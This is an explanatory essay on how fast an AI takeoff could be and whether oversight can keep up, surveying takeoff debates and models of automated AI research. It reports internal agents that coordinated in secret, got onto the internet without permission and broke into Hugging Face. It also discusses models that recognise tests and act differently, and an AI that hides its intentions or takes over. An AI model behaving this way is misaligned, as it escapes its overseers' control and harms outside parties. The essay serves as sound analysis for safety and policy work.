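# How fast an AI takeoff could be, and whether human oversight can keep pace

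## What do "takeoff" and "oversight" mean here?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has seen one, and some people doubt that one will ever come. But the idea is no longer pure speculation, because AI systems now do a good part of the work of building AI systems. Better AI could speed up that work, which would bring better AI sooner. Most new code at the leading AI companies now comes from AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues. The paper's 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those companies.

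Oversight is people's ability to test, understand, monitor, correct and, if necessary, stop an AI system or its development. It includes a security team's test of an unfinished model and a law that requires a company to report an accident. The pace of a takeoff matters because much of this work goes only as fast as people can read, argue and decide.

### Start, duration and shape

Takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts once it has begun, while timelines are about when AI of a given ability arrives. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, draws the same line between when powerful AI arrives and what happens after that. Suppose two forecasters both expect human-level AI in 2028, but one expects vastly superhuman AI in 2029 and the other expects nothing far beyond human level until 2045. They have the same timeline for human-level AI, but their takeoffs differ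 by sixteen years.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra observes that it is now common even for people who worry little about catastrophe to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) within a few years. She suspects that many of them also expect AGI to transform the physical world very slowly, so the disagreement has shifted from when AGI will arrive to how fast it will change the world afterwards.

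Continuity concerns whether ability rises along a curve or jumps from one level to another with nothing in between. A continuous takeoff can still be very short. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without a single jump, and *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes the general point that smooth progress could be steep enough to finish a takeoff in under a year. Some writers have used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* criticises this usage because smooth progress might well reach a given level of ability earlier, since each improvement in AI feeds the next. It is clearer to keep "fast" and "slow" for duration and "continuous" and "discontinuous" for shape.

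Even duration is hard to pin down, because it depends on the chosen start and end points. In the classic definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from AGI to superintelligence, but Cotra calls both terms slippery. A forecaster who sets a low bar for AGI starts counting earlier and so gets a longer takeoff from the same events. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses a more definite interval, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Here "could" means that AI is capable enough and that there is enough computing power to run the necessary copies, whether or not any employer has made the switch.

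Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its effects on the physical world, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work. This is closer to what *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls an impact takeoff than to a capabilities takeoff. The two could happen years apart. A company might have a far-superhuman system in its data centre while factories, hospitals and ministries operated much as before. A forecast of takeoff speed is therefore hard to interpret unless it states its start and end points.

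### How developers make and improve a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-initiated assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while the training algorithm reduces its mistakes by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. According to Chan and colleagues, current training runs can last three months or more.

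Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training makes it useful. Developers may train it further on worked examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes comes from human ratings. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code runs, so training can run on a huge scale without a person marking each attempt. During development, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

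Scaffolding is the software around the model. It gives the model memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it work through a long task in steps. A model equipped this way is called an agent. Developers can change the scaffolding without changing the weights. They can also let a model use more computing power for intermediate reasoning before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

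Improvement during a takeoff therefore does not have to wait for a new pre-training run, because developers can fine-tune an existing model repeatedly and the gains accumulate. This also makes "a new model" an imprecise unit for oversight. With better tools and more time to reason, the same weights may complete tasks that testers did not see them complete a month earlier.

Improvements to AI vary in speed and power. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives examples ranging from decades to invent a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process, to months to devise better pre-training, to seconds to rewrite some scaffolding. He doubts that the quickest loops can go far alone. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding while its weights stay fixed would probably make some gains and then stop improving.

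### Machines that improve machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that AI could drive its own progress. He gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defines it as a machine that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and presumably those machines could design better ones still. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

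Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the next machine could be only slightly better, or take a long time to build. If each round of improvement brought half the gain of the round before, the total gain could never exceed twice the first. Whether the gains grow or shrink, and whether the rounds get shorter, are empirical questions, and Good had no evidence on either.

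The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Ord uses the term broadly. It covers cases in which people still do nearly all the work and cases in which AI does everything, whether a system modifies itself or builds a separate successor. It also leaves the outcome open, since the gains may snowball, may raise the pace of progress by some fixed multiple, or may fizzle out. So recursive self-improvement can be under way without leading to an explosion, and a modest form of it already is. The present loop began with systems that help with part of the job, rather than with a machine that already outclassed everybody, as in Good's argument.

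Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. If one happened at around human-level ability, the takeoff would be fast. A takeoff could also take a decade or more, without an explosion.

Such an acceleration could come from hardware or software. On the hardware side, AI might design better chips (it already assists with chip design) or help produce more of them, but manufacturing chips and building data centres usually takes years. On the software side, AI might find better algorithms, produce better training data, or use existing chips more efficiently. A company can use the improved system in its research almost immediately. A software intelligence explosion would come from software advances alone, without better or additional chips. It would leave people the least time to react, but researchers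 need chips to run experiments, so a fixed stock of hardware could still hold it back.

### What oversight consists of

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Researchers now treat that condition as a technical problem called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system uses its abilities in ways that conflict with those intentions. Alignment is a property of the system, while oversight is something people do, and they need it partly because they cannot assume the system is aligned. Even if a model were well aligned and needed little correction, its overseers would still have to verify that.

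Checks on a new model can begin before the developer's own staff start using it for their work. The main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find ways to make it misbehave. Developers run such tests again before a public release and decide whether to release the model based partly on the results. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a danger does not show that the danger is small, and that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

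So the checking has to continue once a model is in use. Developers monitor systems automatically, close the accounts of users they catch committing crimes, and may open access in stages so that they can still restrict it. When something goes wrong, someone has to find out what happened and tell others who could run into the same fault. Outside auditors can review a model, or whether the company follows its own rules, without relying entirely on the company's word. Laws can require any of these steps, but most were still voluntary when the report appeared in February 2026. During 2025, twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks, which set out what they would do as their models grew more capable. By the time of the report, a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices by law.

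### Inside the company and outside it

A public release makes a model available to customers or to anyone who wants to download it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before a release and sometimes without one. The feedback loop that matters most for a takeoff runs through internal deployment, because a model can help build its successor without any customer using it. People outside the company see much less of this internal use than they do of releases, so a count of public releases could miss much of the change.

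A model used only inside a company can also cause harm outside it, even during testing. Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity evaluations, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

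Chan and colleagues judge that existing mandatory reporting schemes either do not adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify what companies must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment, or placing outside supervisors within some companies, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

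### Two rates

Whether human oversight can keep pace with a takeoff depends on both how fast the capability of AI systems changes and how fast people can learn what has changed and act on it. Institutions that needed several years to respond to each new danger could fall behind even in a ten-year takeoff.

Suppose a thorough review of a model takes six weeks, and the developer deploys an improved model every four. A second review team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still finish two weeks after the developer had replaced the model.

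Governments already face a milder form of this, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Capabilities advance quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Ord adds that recursive self-improvement could make each release a bigger step up from the last, in which case society would lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before facing very powerful ones.

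The second rate can rise too, since AI can help with testing, monitoring and defence. How much it helps depends on how much of the response has to happen in the physical world. Chan and colleagues suggest that in computer security, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to patients one at a time.

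## What are the arguments for a fast and for a slow takeoff?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes his classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The difference matters for oversight because a parliament could pass several laws during a slow takeoff, but a fast one could end before officials had met to discuss it.

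Later writers kept Bostrom's terms but changed the durations they cover. Many now argue about takeoffs lasting from a few months to ten years, most of which he would have called moderate. They disagree on whether a three-year takeoff is fast or slow, so their arguments are easier to compare than their labels.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an influential early case for a very fast takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he took up Good's idea of machines that design better machines and asked what return an AI would get from reinvesting its mental work in a larger, faster or better-designed mind.

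He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's team ran the reactor at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until they shut it down after 28 minutes. The output grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, when fission products decay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same increase would have taken under two seconds.

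Yudkowsky adds that he is not claiming AI must behave like uranium. But Fermi's uranium pile shows that a small, smooth change (Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches) can take a system from levelling off to climbing steadily. It also shows that the speed of the climb depends on the generation time, which is how long one round takes to feed the next.

He then sketches what AI would be like at different values of k. If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For many problems in computer science, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself might gain only in proportion to log(*w*), and reinvesting that gain would add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky places the last many decades of world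 economic growth in this range. If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, the first AI to get sustained returns improves itself vastly by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

His main evidence for the explosive case is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to improve as they got better. He admits in a footnote that this version is "incredibly oversimplified". He also argues that people have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains. The inventors of farming and science could build better tools, but could not give themselves more or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so he expects its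 growth to be sharply faster than humanity's.

I think the evolutionary evidence is weak, because it comes from a single lineage and natural selection is a very different process from software research. It does count against the view that each step up in intelligence must be vastly harder than the one before, but it doesn't show how many steps AI researchers can take before they start to run out of good ideas.

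A sudden takeoff by a single project also requires ability to increase in large jumps. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that human evolution shows such a jump too. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but only humans build nuclear plants. Natural selection adds few genes at a time, so a fairly small change in design must have made an enormous range of skills possible. If AI has a similar core of general ability, one research team could find it and leave everyone else behind.

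### Hanson's many small insights

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any team could do so. He and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the question for a decade when they debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and they debated it again in person in 2011. In a 1998 mailing-list message quoted in Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity* (1998), Hanson wrote that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since expertise takes years of reading and experience, he inferred that lots of little insights matter more.

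In a passage from *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016), Hanson argues against what he calls a local intelligence explosion, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead. If useful innovations are mostly small, and thousands of firms and laboratories hold a few each, this team cannot advance faster than the rest of the world combined, because it would have to rediscover or buy most of what the others know.

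Hanson still expects rapid change. According to a later statement of his in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries. Afterwards, output might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. So he and Yudkowsky disagree more about where growth would happen than about how fast it could eventually become. Explosive growth inside one project could leave governments and rival firms able only to watch. Growth across a whole economy would be harder to miss, and more people would have some influence over it.

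Hanson also thought intelligence was too complex for a hard takeoff to be plausible. In notes on a conversation with him, Open Philanthropy (2016) countered that a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly, and that it could acquire the complexity through learning. AI has developed more like that. Pre-training is one general procedure, but it produces a single model that can do many kinds of work. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that GPT-3, an early language model, had already refuted Hanson's expectation of separate progress in each field, and he seems right about this. But Hanson's doubts about the small team have held up well, because pre-training a frontier model now takes so many chips.

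### Christiano's doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the standard version of the slow view in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output, meaning everything the world economy produces, doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, there is an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

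Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which output doubles in four years, would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. It requires growth of about 19% a year. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano put current world growth at 3–4% and quoted 5.5% for 2006–2007. At 3.5%, output takes twenty years to double. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* puts the fastest doubling of United States output at about fifteen years.

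A slow takeoff could also feel sudden to the people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching total human output to producing three times as much. If human output stays constant, the economy grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% over the five years ending with that doubling. With a little ordinary human growth added, output more than doubles over the first four of those years, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet somebody reading the economic statistics would see nothing odd in the first year and would then have perhaps three years to react.

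Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He expects the earlier AI to have transformed the world by the time the later one arrives. He guessed that the gap between AI that brings 50% annual growth and AI that brings 100% would be years, not months or decades. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting an AI that is mediocre at improving itself, and so improves more slowly, to come before one that is excellent at it. He called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

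Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or running an economy, so that kind of usefulness unsurprisingly appeared abruptly, as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, and he expects whatever people deliberately optimise to improve more smoothly.

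### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky replied that precursors always exist but often do not matter. An hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. Nobody with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon built a company worth 10% as much slightly earlier. Some thresholds also depend on the situation rather than the technology. An AI that can hide 95% of its intentions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting, so a small gain in skill could cause a large change in behaviour.

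Yudkowsky also denied that economic statistics would give any warning. He and Christiano agreed that regulation slows the use of new technology, but Yudkowsky thought it mattered far more. He said that designing a vaccine already takes only about a day, while getting permission to sell it takes years, so smarter AI would barely raise economic output until it was powerful enough to act without permission. He thought growth would most likely stay around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

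Christiano thought this underrated the effect of investment. DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo could leap ahead because few people had spent much on the problem. As investment in a field grows, researchers use up the easy gains, and big leaps at the leading edge become rare. If a system could transform the world in a day, he argued, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have transformed it first. He imagined AI making all AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after another six months, then again after three. If those intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year. So the takeoff Christiano described can still end very quickly, but people get some warning before it does.

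Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve step by step until they greatly sped up programming, and spending on AI research to rise from about $10 billion a year to perhaps trillions. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large markup, though he admitted that he had lost a similar investment bet over the previous year. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. He thought the decisive system might be a strange prototype from outside the areas of heavy investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was.

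Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim that events had proved other people wrong unless he made predictions of his own. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that Yudkowsky is mistaken. If AI becomes dangerous by crossing a threshold, the years before may look much the same as they would if Christiano were right. This is a problem for anyone who has to prepare, because the evidence that would confirm Yudkowsky's theory may arrive too late to use.

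### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 report tried to replace these intuitions with a calculation of how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, an AI's ability depends on its "effective compute", the computing power used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and software, leading to even better AI.

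The main inputs are the effective compute that AGI requires and the gap in effective compute between the start and end points of the takeoff. Davidson's best guess was that the final system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that could do 20% of tasks. He expected effective compute in training to grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap would take nearly six years to close at fivefold annual growth, or two years at hundredfold growth.

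Davidson's median takeoff, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, lasted about three years. He gave a 25% chance that it would take less than one year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten, but warned that these figures were not robust. His central guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. If it took only 10^31, the chance of a takeoff in under a year would rise to about 40%. So in this model, if AGI is easier to build than Davidson thought, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is shorter.

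The 10,000-fold gap is a compromise between conflicting pieces of evidence. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, which in an AI model might correspond to ten times the training compute. That suggests a small gap and a takeoff lasting months. On the other hand, machines may already do more than 80% of the mental tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that are far from able to do all of them. AI could likewise automate the tasks that suit it and remain unable to do the rest for years.

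In Planned Obsolescence, Davidson explains why he expects smooth progress to become so steep. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can run a huge number of copies on the same chips. He starts from an estimate that GPT-4's training took about 3 × 10^25 operations and assumes it lasted four months, which comes to about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. GPT-4 would need about 10^12 operations to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training chips could therefore produce about three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each.

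He then supposed that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would take a hundred times as much computing power, but running a copy would take only ten times as much, so the number of simultaneous tasks would rise tenfold per generation and reach tens of millions two generations after GPT-4. Davidson called these two generations GPT-5 and GPT-6, referring to their size rather than to the products OpenAI later released under those names. If each copy worked as well as an average OpenAI researcher, a research staff of hundreds would grow to tens of millions, roughly a 100,000-fold increase. Davidson thought AI could be capable of easily overthrowing humanity less than a year later.

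A workforce 100,000 times larger would speed up research by less than 100,000 times because, as Davidson points out, researchers duplicate one another's work and some work can't be sped up by adding people. But even a small fraction of that speedup could be dramatic, and it would not require a sudden insight of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

### The outside world as a speed limit

All these writers think AI research would drive a takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that the world outside AI research sets the pace. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), Narayanan gives the example of an AI agent that books travel. It has to learn to handle thousands of odd cases, often by doing real tasks in real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers do not like being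 test subjects.

In Narayanan's experience, research tools that write reports worked better than shopping agents because a poor paragraph does less harm than a wrong purchase. He also distinguishes capability from reliability, because a system that can do a task may not do it dependably. When AI takes over some tasks, people move to those it cannot do, so he expects the shift to companies run by AI to take decades. He predicts that AI will affect people outside AI companies gradually, whatever happens inside them.

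Cotra replied that AI may not have to learn in the outside world. Developers can train it on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, and the skills may transfer. After ten million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. She also suspects that unreliability comes from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. If AI reached human level at those, many applications could become reliable at about the same time, without developers having to perfect each one.

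Cotra also argues that the danger depends on where the first explosive consequence appears. She accepts that AI will take a long time to replace every last job, because the most cautious professions will hold out longest, but criminals do not wait for a regulator's approval. She worries most about companies that use AI almost entirely to develop better AI and put minimal effort into products. The public could then encounter a far more capable system with little preparation. Narayanan finds this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to come through deployment.

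Davidson's estimates are consistent with both views. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but thought that putting aligned AI to work in more than 95% of tasks would take about ten. Misaligned AI might act before anyone deploys it. So the speed limit Narayanan describes protects people from disruption mainly when AI accepts human decisions.

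### What events have tested so far

So far, AI has developed more as Christiano and Hanson expected, through enormous investment and a succession of improving models. Cotra said in 2025 that OpenAI's founders had probably thought in 2015 that AI might resemble the atomic bomb, with one big insight to develop and scale up. She said "we're definitely not there". Coding assistants went from weak tools to writing most new code at the leading AI companies within about five years, roughly the path Christiano described. But his forecast about Nvidia was wrong, as the company remains the leading supplier of AI chips.

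Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario got one sequence of events wrong. In it, an AI improved itself until the quick gains ran out, and only then became able to, for example, predict the structure of proteins. By 2021, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, could predict protein structures well enough to start replacing other methods, without a preceding intelligence explosion. This does not refute the theory behind the scenario, since Yudkowsky had warned that any concrete story adds many extra assumptions. But it suggests that impressive abilities can arrive one at a time.

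Yudkowsky did better on the one clear bet he and Christiano made. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results in 2025. Christiano had said in advance that such a result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that it would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem-proving had attracted little investment. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) also plays down the result, because the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and neither system solved the much harder sixth. The result gives some support to Yudkowsky's expectation of surprises, but it hardly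 tests his threshold.

Christiano's definition has not yet been tested, because world output has not grown by 10% in a year, let alone doubled in four. Narayanan's view can be checked sooner, because he told Cotra what would change his mind. It would be "a big shift" for him if a general-purpose assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights arrived in 2025 or 2026, or if an agent learned a messy real-world job mostly in the laboratory. He would also find it "really strong evidence" if AI companies began trusting their own systems with team leadership, purchasing and large sums of money. Having AI write most of the code is a step in that direction, but a manager can still review the code before it runs.

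The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 bears on Narayanan and Cotra's disagreement about warnings. Narayanan had said in 2025 that cybersecurity was doing fairly well, and that he expected dangers to appear in smaller forms first if people measured properly. Cotra had worried about systems that outsiders know little about. The harm came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, as her argument would suggest, but it was also limited enough to serve as the kind of early warning he expected.

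## When would AI-assisted research keep accelerating itself?

Yudkowsky's comparison with the Chicago pile relied on a single number, k, which he had no way to measure for AI. Economists use a similar number for research and can estimate it from the history of a field. This number depends on how much extra research better AI makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power that each AI needs. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each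 time but the work triples, so each halving takes longer and progress slows.

Suppose instead that the second halving takes only three papers, and the work grows by half at each step rather than tripling. The pair finish in a month and a half, and every later step takes three-quarters as long as the one before. An endless series of such steps would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

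### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI software it is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software quality, A, improves at a given moment. In an example from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), A has tripled if the models of 2025 need a third of the computing power that the models of 2024 needed to reach the same performance. E is research labour, the amount of useful work that human or artificial researchers do.

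The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, so economists usually assume that λ is 1 or less. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 62%.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which happens because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes a team of constant size twice as long as the one before, and a higher β makes the slowdown worse. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

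As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. Suppose every software advance reduces the compute needed to run AI. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. Developers might instead use the advances to train more capable systems. In that case, E stays proportional to A only if the effective number of researchers rises in line with the gains in ability. Chan and colleagues make this assumption but call it "potentially questionable".

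The growth rate is the percentage by which software improves each month. Each doubling of A now multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because further progress is more difficult. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. The growth rate therefore rises if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1.

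Here r always means λ/β, but Ord uses the letter for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, the power of A that remains after he combines the equation with the growth of the AI workforce. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same, but they generally differ elsewhere.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. These give an r of about 1.39. When A doubles, the workforce effect multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and the difficulty effect divides it by 2.01, so the growth rate rises by about 31%. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

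They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the computing power needed for training. The table compares their case with one in which λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | r ≈ 1.39 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
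| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine together | about 17 months | about 107 months |

After nine doublings in the accelerating case, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the slowing case, the same nine doublings take almost nine years, and the pace keeps falling.

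If the accelerating case continued without end, all the doublings would take about 19 months in total, after which software quality would be infinite. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then. Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models believes growth would become infinite. He compares the models to exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well until some limit flattens the curve. A model that worked for only 17 months could still cover an enormous range of ability. Ord also shows that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

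Besides r, the 17-month figure depends on the length of the first doubling and the difference between λ and β. It is proportional to the first doubling, so if that took eight months, as an older estimate for language models suggests, nine doublings would take about 30 months. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months from the same first doubling.

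This is a weakness, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They have too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and only hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. So their work is better evidence on whether fully automated research would accelerate than on how soon it would be ten times as fast.

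### How many automated researchers?

The equation also needs a starting workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate it by dividing the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that correspond to one day of a researcher's work. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. For the tokens per researcher-day, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives a workforce of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the frontier companies currently employ. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

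The estimate assumes that an AI with the skill of a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assumes that all of OpenAI's running capacity goes to research and none to customers. Eth and Davidson consider a much less favourable start, in which AI has to think for thousands of seconds to do as much as a human expert does in one. Ten million AI systems would then equal only a few thousand experts.

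They do not expect such a start to last, because the cost of running AI falls quickly. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of the drop. At those rates, the same budget would support a hundred times as many automated researchers after about eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

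The size of the workforce affects how fast research goes when full automation begins, while r determines whether it then speeds up or slows down. The 17-month calculation starts from the present pace, so it leaves out any initial jump. Eth and Davidson guess that the extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month, Chan and colleagues' nine doublings would take less than four months.

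With λ at 0.7, the equation implies that going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make progress about 630 times faster, but Eth and Davidson guess that it would be three to six times faster. Some caution is sensible because, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year. Nobody has observed a research field whose workforce grew 10,000-fold in a short time.

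### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because the equation applies to human research too. If software quality and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of effort. For example, if effort doubles every twelve months and software quality doubles every eight, r is 1.5.

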